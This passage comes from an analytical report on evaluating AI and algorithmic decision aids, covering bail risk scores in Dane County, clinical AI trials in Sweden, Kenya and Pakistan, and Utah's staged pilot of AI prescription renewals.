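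In their estimate, Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as the correct decision whenever the person would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. In the group without the PSA, 53 of the 238 people who received cash bail were arrested again anyway. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that removing it would require stronger assumptions.

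### How the trial may have changed the judge

Court commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the vast majority of the hearings. He told the researchers that as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in the cases without a printout. If his guesses were good, he was partly using the PSA in both groups, and the trial would have underestimated its effect.

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the design of such a trial can change how judges respond to the score. A judge who sees a score in only half of her cases may ignore it to treat everyone alike, but might rely on it if it came with every file. Suppose that seeing the score in half of her cases leads her to follow 20% of the recommendations she would otherwise reject, and seeing it in all of them leads her to follow 30%. A trial that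 showed her the score in half of her cases would then find only two thirds of the effect it would have in normal use, when every case has a score.

The error can also go the other way. Raji and Liu describe a judge who responds less as the number of high-risk warnings grows. Showing her only half of the scores would make her more responsive than in normal use. They simulated several kinds of judge using the Dane County records, and in one simulation the estimated effect for non-white women changed by up to a factor of ten. The simulations assume how judges behave, and nobody has observed judges acting this way in a trial.

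Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case influenced the next and found nothing significant. Raji and Liu object that this test compares different orderings of the cases, and the judge sees the score half of the time in every ordering. They propose randomising by judge instead, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. This is a good design for a large city, but a court with only two judges couldn't tell the effect of the score from the difference between the judges. Dane County effectively had one judge, so its trial also can't show how a different judge would have responded.

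The statistical method assumes that the PSA can influence a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision, but two other features of the trial could violate that assumption. Hanson usually mentioned the PSA aloud when he announced his decision, and a defendant who hears "high risk" in court may act differently afterwards. The automatic supervision levels are a more serious problem, because the PSA changed how closely staff supervised people even when it had no effect on bail.

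### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. According to The Intercept (2020), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," she said. Kentucky had no randomly chosen comparison group, so other changes in its courts may explain part of the rise and fall. Even so, a court that evaluated its score after six months would have expected a much larger lasting increase than the one that occurred.

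In Virginia, judges use risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that public safety did not detectably improve and imprisonment did not detectably fall. The 2019 version reported longer sentences for people with high scores, shorter ones for people with low scores, and signs that judges used the scores less over time.

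Virginia's judges often departed from the recommendations for young defendants. Youth raises the risk score, because young people reoffend more often, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may understand the risk but think other things matter more. Override rates therefore don't show whether judges misread the risk or gave it less weight.

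In all three places judges responded to the scores, but less than the designers had hoped, and researchers found no clear improvement in the outcomes the scores were meant to improve. By contrast, a Kentucky rule change that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail, cut total hours in detention by 43% (Albright 2025). Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A county that mainly wants to keep fewer people in jail may therefore achieve more by changing its release rules than by giving judges better advice.

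### Whether judges are right to override a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These results seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, in which following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail.

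Where each place drew the line between release and bail may partly explain the difference. Dane County's formula recommended bail more readily than the judge imposed it, so following it would produce more unnecessary bail even if the scores ranked people well. The two studies also looked at different algorithms and courts. One judge decided most of the Dane County cases, and he may have been one of the few who override well.

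Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, studied 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. According to Courthouse News, he estimates that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting who will miss court. This figure doesn't show how much accuracy would improve without those mistakes, although the article takes it to mean that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. Rambachan says the effects of replacing judges with an algorithm are ambiguous and depend on what policymakers want to achieve.

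Rambachan's finding is compatible with the results from Dane County. If judges make predictable mistakes, a good score could help them, but only if it corrects those mistakes and the judges use it. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) cites research showing that judges in New York City do not follow the recommendations of the city's bail risk assessment and are not consistent across races when they depart from them.

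A score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately, but they also gave risk more weight. This slightly widened the racial gap in detention in the bail cases and reduced the aid granted in the loan cases by 8.3%. The participants weren't judges and their decisions had no real consequences, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a courtroom. The fall in signature bonds for people with a score of 5 in Dane County fits this account, but Hanson may also have learned something new about those defendants from the score.

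The study of bail and loans shows why a court should measure judges' decisions as well as their predictions. A judge could become better at estimating risk and still make worse decisions, because judges are legally required to do more than minimize risk. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on written warnings to keep judges from giving a risk score too much weight, but a court can't tell from the warnings whether seeing the score changes how a judge weighs risk.

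### What a court should have required

By 2018 at least 28 states used risk scores in sentencing, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Imai and colleagues knew of no randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score with real judges before the one that began in Dane County in 2017. Most courts therefore adopted these tools without knowing whether judges would decide better with them.

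A court should first check the score on its own past cases. The PSA's designers meant it to work anywhere in the United States, but its accuracy varies by place. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that in one South Dakota county the PSA predicted missed court dates poorly and new arrests only fairly well. Both predictions were less accurate for Native American people than for white people. Such a check covers only people whom judges released, but it can still reveal that a score barely separates high-risk people from low-risk ones.

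The court should also have estimated how much its decisions could affect the outcomes it cared about. If bail deters only one defendant in 20, even an excellent score will do little to reduce crime, and the court should aim for less unnecessary bail or fewer days in jail instead. It could then have written down a pass mark, such as a 10% fall in days in jail with no more than a two-percentage-point rise in missed court dates. Dane County's trial tracked five measures with the hope of improving "some or all" of them, which would have made it easy to declare success if any one had improved.

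The choice of measure also determines how long the trial must run. Detecting a fall in new arrests from 27% to 25% would take about 7,500 cases in each group. Dane County had about 2,200 eligible hearings in the first year, so it would have needed almost seven years. Several counties running the trial together could finish much sooner, and they would have enough judges for some to always see the score and others to never see it. Kentucky's experience suggests the counties should keep measuring for several years after the score becomes routine.

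The trial should also have covered every use of the score, including the supervision levels that took effect without anyone choosing them. A court could approve the PSA for bail and still require staff to set supervision levels themselves.

A judge's confidence in the score is not enough to justify adopting it. In December 2019 Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect. Eight days later, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final results were still four years away, and the announcement did not make the wider use conditional on them.

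Clark-Bernhardt wrote that the pretrial subcommittee of the Dane County Community Justice Council would keep monitoring the PSA. The council heard the final results in January 2024, but its *2024 Year in Review* says that staff shortages had put the council on hiatus for more than a year and that its subcommittees could not meet. The county could have avoided depending on the subcommittee by agreeing in 2017 that half of the cases would stay without the PSA until the final results arrived. This would have taken almost no extra work, since staff already calculated the score for everyone and would only have had to keep printing it for half of the cases.

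## Testing whether clinicians decide better with AI advice

Researchers have run many more randomised trials of AI advice in medicine than in courts. A clinic can usually follow up its patients whatever the doctor decided, so selective labels are less of a problem than in bail hearings. But most of these trials measure how well doctors do on written cases, and only a few measure patient outcomes.

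### Breast screening in Sweden

One of the largest trials with patient outcomes is MASAI, which Lund University ran within Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to a control group or an AI group. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

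The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The AI group had 82 among 53,043 women (1.55 per 1,000), and the control group had 93 among 52,872 (1.76 per 1,000).

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not establish any reduction. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12%, it would have needed more than half a million women in each group.

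The trial did show that AI-supported screening is not much worse than the control group's screening, which is what it set out to test. The researchers had specified in their protocol that the new method would count as "non-inferior" if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The upper limit was 18%, so the method only just qualified. The result is still useful because radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, and a region short of radiologists might gladly accept similar results for much less work. But the choice of margin is a value judgment. At the control group's rate, a 20% rise would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

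Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group (about 80%) and 262 of the 355 in the control group (74%), a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more. Presumably many women in the control group also had cancers that nobody found within two years. Finding such cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would do more harm than good. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that studies of later screening rounds will help establish the long-term benefits and risks.

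In the MASAI trial, the software's score determined whether a second radiologist read the mammogram, so its role went beyond advice. The trial therefore supports using the software only as part of an arrangement in which at least one fairly experienced radiologist reads every image. A hospital that used the same software with junior staff, or with no radiologist for the lowest scores, could not rely on this result.

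### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship and usually works without a doctor. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can choose to open. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge the warning before continuing but may then ignore it.

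*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

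A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one avoided in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

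During the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda then appointed champions in each clinic, coached individual clinicians and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. After that, the tool's effect grew. The campaign increased the model's influence without changing its formal role, and a clinic that installed only the software might see a smaller benefit. Clinicians also face pressure to clear red alerts that are wrong.

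A second trial began days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Most of the researchers came from outside Penda, including a Kenyan medical research programme and the University of Birmingham. The health charity PATH sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation funded it. This time nobody offered clinicians extra incentives to follow the advice. The main outcome was treatment failure, including death and unresolved symptoms, within 14 days.

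Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but gives no indication that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the AI. The researchers' best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

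The trial also suggests that clinicians can rely on advice too little. In these clinics, they ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28%.

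### Outcomes that only resemble benefit

A surrogate outcome is a measure that stands in for the result people care about. Marks on written cases, agreement with experts and ratings of a doctor's notes are surrogates for patients' health. Even interval cancers are a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, though a much closer one. Surrogates are attractive because they are quick to collect and change more readily than the final result, so a trial needs fewer people.

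The second Kenyan trial shows how a surrogate can mislead. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Yet the trial found no detectable improvement in treatment failure, the use of antibiotics for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure. Care may have improved too little for the trial to detect, or the tool may have mostly improved the notes, since a clinician prompted to record more will look more careful on paper even if the patient gets the same treatment.

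In the first Kenyan study, the share of visits in which the tool initially raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had improved their own practice, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to stop the alert from appearing. Physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer. The human ratings are safer evidence because a model may rate notes more favorably when another model helped to shape them.

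But measuring patient outcomes can miss real benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told reporters about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. An alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A trial that counts treatment failures within 14 days might not register that case. Serious failures are also rare in primary care. Bilal Mateen of PATH, who co-wrote the second trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

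An institution should therefore choose the outcome closest to the people affected among those it can measure with useful precision, and treat the surrogates as supporting evidence. For the rent office, eviction data take longer to collect than a senior reviewer's ratings, but better notes alone would not reduce the number of households evicted.

### When the advice is deliberately wrong

A trial of ordinary use may contain too few AI errors to show how people respond to them, so researchers can plant some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into GPT-4o's advice on three of the cases.

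Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. These figures are averages over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the advice did no damage in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. The averages also include people who may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

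The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The AI's error rate was also unrealistically high. A doctor who notices two bad suggestions in an hour may become suspicious of the third, while one who sees a bad suggestion once a month may not be looking for it. Because errors would be rarer in practice, the total harm could be much smaller than in the trial, even if each error is harder to catch.

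Experience partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An institution that tests a system only on its senior staff will probably underestimate how often its newest staff follow wrong advice.

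Inexperienced staff may also benefit most from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Evaluators should therefore report results separately by experience level.

### Why a doctor can make a strong system less accurate

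In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. Their 2026 analysis of generative AI gave similar results.

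The difficulty for clinicians is knowing when to defer to the AI's advice. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions. The doctor is right 75% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 135 | 45 | 180 |
| AI wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

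The doctor and the AI disagree in 60 cases, and the AI is right in 45 of them. If the doctor always defers to the AI, she gets 180 right, the same as the AI alone. If she could always tell who was right, she would get 195. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she gets only 165, which is better than working alone but worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, she must pick the right answer in more than three quarters of the disagreements. This is hard because she has just reached a different conclusion in those cases and probably has reasons for it.

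Two trials with the same written cases show that the size of the loss depends partly on how people use the system. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) then tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 American physicians. The physician and the model each assessed the case, and the system produced a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with criticism of each diagnosis.

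Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either combination. The customised system therefore removed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found, but there was still no sign that adding a doctor improved on the model. The 75% came from the first answers of the same physicians who scored 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, so some of their improvement may have come from a second look at the case.

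These comparisons probably favour the AI, because someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic has to find those facts, and may notice that a patient is pale or frightened when the record doesn't mention it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models as diagnostic aids have used written cases or similarly structured tasks. The finding that AI does better alone should carry most weight for work that consists of reading a complete file. Much of a benefits office's work is closer to that than a doctor's is, provided the claimant has sent everything in.

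### Explanations that persuade

Suppliers often add explanations so that users can tell good advice from bad. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether this works. In their first experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs of skin marks showed a harmless mole or melanoma. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that mattered to the prediction, some saw similar images, and some read an explanation by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's answers without the AI.

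| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right, and did not help them spot errors. When the AI was right, people trusted even poor explanations.

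The explanations still raised average accuracy, because the AI was usually right. If people responded in the same way at other error rates, the AI with written explanations would help them on average until it was wrong in about 39% of cases, compared with about 37% for the prediction alone. But average accuracy is a poor guide here, because most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and missing a melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary appointment.

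In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named likely diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by about 21 points, from 11.5%, and wrong advice did almost no harm. Physicians gained most from the bare prediction (about 26 points) and least from the written explanations (about 18), although that difference was not statistically significant. The explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu, who attributes the difference to clinicians already having a diagnosis in mind and checking the AI against it, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion.

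The experiment is weak evidence that physicians resist bad advice, though Xu's account may well be right. Physicians who are right in only 11.5% of cases have very little accuracy to lose when the AI is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, where doctors with sound advice scored about 85%, wrong advice lowered scores a great deal. But medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did in the same skin task, so training probably helps. A caseworker in her first month may respond more like the laypeople.

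An institution can run the same kind of test on its own system by showing some staff the recommendation alone and others the recommendation with its reasons. The test should include cases where the institution knows the recommendation is wrong. If the reasons help staff only when the system is right, the institution should not count them as a safeguard.

### Own judgment first or advice first

Many designers recommend that people record their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that the advice does not anchor them. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders, and their results support putting the human first less clearly than they claim. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, for both the public and physicians. Seeing the AI first increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right, by 19 points among physicians who read written explanations. But the study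 had only about 19 physicians for each combination of order and explanation, and each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions.

Everett and colleagues found that physicians scored slightly higher when they saw the AI first. The overall difference of 3 points was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better. One would expect this with a model that did better than the doctors, since anchoring on a good answer raises the score. Anchoring would lower the score on cases the model gets wrong.

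Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is still worthwhile for many decisions, because it records what they thought without it. In Everett's trial, physicians' scores on diagnoses and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 8%. An institution that records answers both before and after the advice can see how often the advice corrects a mistake and how often it introduces one. Forming a view first may also help staff keep their skills.

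Asking for a first judgment before showing the AI's advice takes time, though perhaps not much. Physicians who went first took 688 seconds per case, and those who saw the AI's advice first took 631. Excluding six people who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to about a minute and a half. The larger risk is that busy staff will type anything into the first box to reveal the advice. A rent office could ask for a first judgment in a random tenth of cases and get most of the information with a tenth of the effort.

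The AI can also anchor on the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett's trial, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first and 3% when the AI did. A second opinion that repeats the first adds false reassurance, so the software should produce its advice from the file alone, before it receives the doctor's answer.

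### Whether trials are too slow

Suppliers now replace models every few months, and a trial can take years, so an institution that waits for a published trial of the exact model it wants to use might never get one. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and its results appeared about a year after the last patient enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" because newer models are likely to reason better.

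Much of the delay, however, comes from steps that an institution can shorten. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. Most of the remaining time went to analysis, writing and publication, and an institution making its own decision does not have to wait for a journal. Building the trial into routine work makes it faster still. Penda's record system already controlled who saw the alerts and stored the notes, so the first study could include about 500 visits a day. The second trial, in which research assistants asked each patient for consent before the consultation, enrolled about 110 patients a day. Reaching the 139,000 people that Mateen mentions would take about nine months at the first rate and more than three years at the second.

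The faster, routine study obtained outcomes for only 39% of its patients, whereas the slower trial lost about 1% to follow-up. Institutions with good records of what happens to people, such as court summonses or hospital admissions, can avoid much of this trade-off between speed and completeness because they don't need to telephone anybody.

An earlier trial can also still be useful after a change of model. Before switching, an office could run both versions on the same 1,000 files. If the recommendations match in 970, and staff see only the recommendation, the new version can directly change at most 3% of decisions, and people can review those 30 files by hand. If they match in only 700, the new version is different enough that the office should test its staff again. This comparison is less reassuring for systems that write summaries or explanations, because a more fluent version can change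 how much people rely on it even when its conclusions are the same.

The office could also keep the trial running. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could swap in another model, and a clinic network using that design could give each new version to a random half of its clinicians for the first few weeks. Analysts would have to evaluate each version separately, since a bad update could go unnoticed if its results were pooled with those of several good ones.

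A newer model won't necessarily help clinicians as much as an older one did in a trial, because staff may check a better model less and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

The objection is strongest for small institutions and rare harms. Even with a well-designed trial, a rent office with 500 applications a month could not measure a change in evictions before its supplier replaced the model. It could run a trial jointly with other cities that use the same system, or test only whether caseworkers catch planted errors, which takes a few dozen people and an afternoon. If it can do neither, it has no evidence that its caseworkers decide better with the advice, and the supplier's fast release schedule does not justify giving the system more influence.

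## Granting the role in stages

A system can pass every test and still fail in daily work, because the tests cover only some of the cases and the staff taking part know that somebody is watching. An institution can limit the damage by first giving the system a small role, checking its work closely and using the results to decide whether to expand the role.

The grant should be in writing. It should state what the system may do and in which cases, who approved this, how much of the output people will check at each stage, which results allow the system to move to the next stage, and which end the arrangement. If it leaves out the last two, the system will probably advance because time has passed and nothing terrible has happened.

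### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system built by Doctronic handle prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions. Normally only a licensed professional may authorise these renewals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer a chatbot's questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The software also checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

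The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is public and, despite its title, was signed in October 2025 by the office's director, the director of the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic's chief executive. The contract restricts the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for about 190 listed drugs and bars it from starting treatments, changing doses or handling controlled substances. Review by doctors decreases over three phases.

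| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In phase 1 the system is a decision input, because a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. From phase 2 on, the state delegates the decision to the system, and a patient may take the pills before a doctor looks at the case. The step from phase 1 to phase 2 is therefore much bigger than the step from phase 2 to phase 3. The rent office wants only a decision input, so it would stay in the equivalent of phase 1. Its caseworkers would still decide every application, and its stages would change only how many cases the system covers and how many a second person checks.

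### How many cases doctors must review

Published accounts of the pilot's phases conflict. In January, the law firm Hooper Lundy wrote in *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed contract sets the limit at 250 patients in all. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 of its own. The office gives no date for the change, so it is unclear why Hooper Lundy was already describing a separate count for each drug class in January.

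The new rule is much better because under the old one, the first 250 cases might have included only ten prescriptions for blood thinners, and those drugs would have advanced with the rest. By the rule of three, 250 reviews without a serious error put a group's rate of serious errors below about 1.2%. After only ten such reviews, the rate could still be as high as about 26%. With nine groups at 250 reviews each, doctors would review 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advanced.

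The other conflict concerns phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. But the contract requires doctors to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients in that phase, with sampling in phase 3. The office's list of changes to the contract includes no change to the phase 2 requirement.

### What counts as passing

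The contract lists several benchmarks for phase 1, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. The office must approve the move to phase 2, which is a safeguard, but outsiders can't tell what result would make it refuse.

Utah's agreement with another company, Legion Health, does set figures. Legion's system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the system's decisions in a first stage of 250 requests, and more than 99% in a second stage of 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about one chance in eight of passing the first stage by luck and almost none of passing the second.

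A very high pass mark can also be a mistake, because doctors disagree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed among themselves. If two careful doctors agree on 91% of cases, a 98% pass mark requires more agreement than good judgment would produce, and the easiest way for reviewers to reach it is to approve nearly everything.

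An institution could instead have two people judge the same files without the AI, measure how often they agree, and require the AI's rate of agreement with reviewers to come within a fixed margin of theirs. It would also need a separate limit on errors that could do serious harm. Similarly, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now asks newly participating companies to report publicly how often reviewers disagree with the AI compared with how often they disagree with each other, and to give the date of each phase change and the results behind it.

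### The first five months

In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. Doctors called 31% of the escalations overly cautious. The table converts these percentages into cases.

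| | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 698 |
| Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor called the escalation overly cautious | 87 |

These are encouraging results for a new system, and most of its apparent mistakes were on the safe side. But the 97% agreement rate is flattering, because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, which could raise the rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also looked at the renewals that the first doctors approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have supported only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

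The sample was small, and neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. If the AI had recommended 180 renewals, for example, the 95% confidence interval for a 91% rate of agreement by the first doctor would be 86% to 94%.

Agreement between the AI and doctors is also weak evidence of what happened to patients. Doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit. The absence of reports is mildly reassuring, but a patient who falls at home because their blood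 pressure is too low may never connect the fall with the renewal.

Adam Oskowitz, who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had escalated unnecessarily. The office said it was in no hurry for that change. Its caution makes sense, because the additional approvals would come from cases the system had escalated as doubtful, and the earlier reviews would not cover them. TechTarget also cites Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, who warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without the scrutiny it first received. A grant should therefore specify which changes send the system back to the start of a stage.

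### Who the reviewers work for

The doctors in these results worked for Doctronic. They may have been conscientious, but their employer needed good results to reach phase 2, and each objection they raised could delay it. In March 2026, the medical journal commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* objected that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one and is having a third party validate the company's data.

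Separate employment is only part of independence. An independent reviewer should be able to do all of the following:

- choose which cases to check, including ones where everyone agreed
- record a judgment before seeing the AI's output
- consult the original source, such as the clinic's record, or telephone the patient
- report directly to whoever approves the next stage

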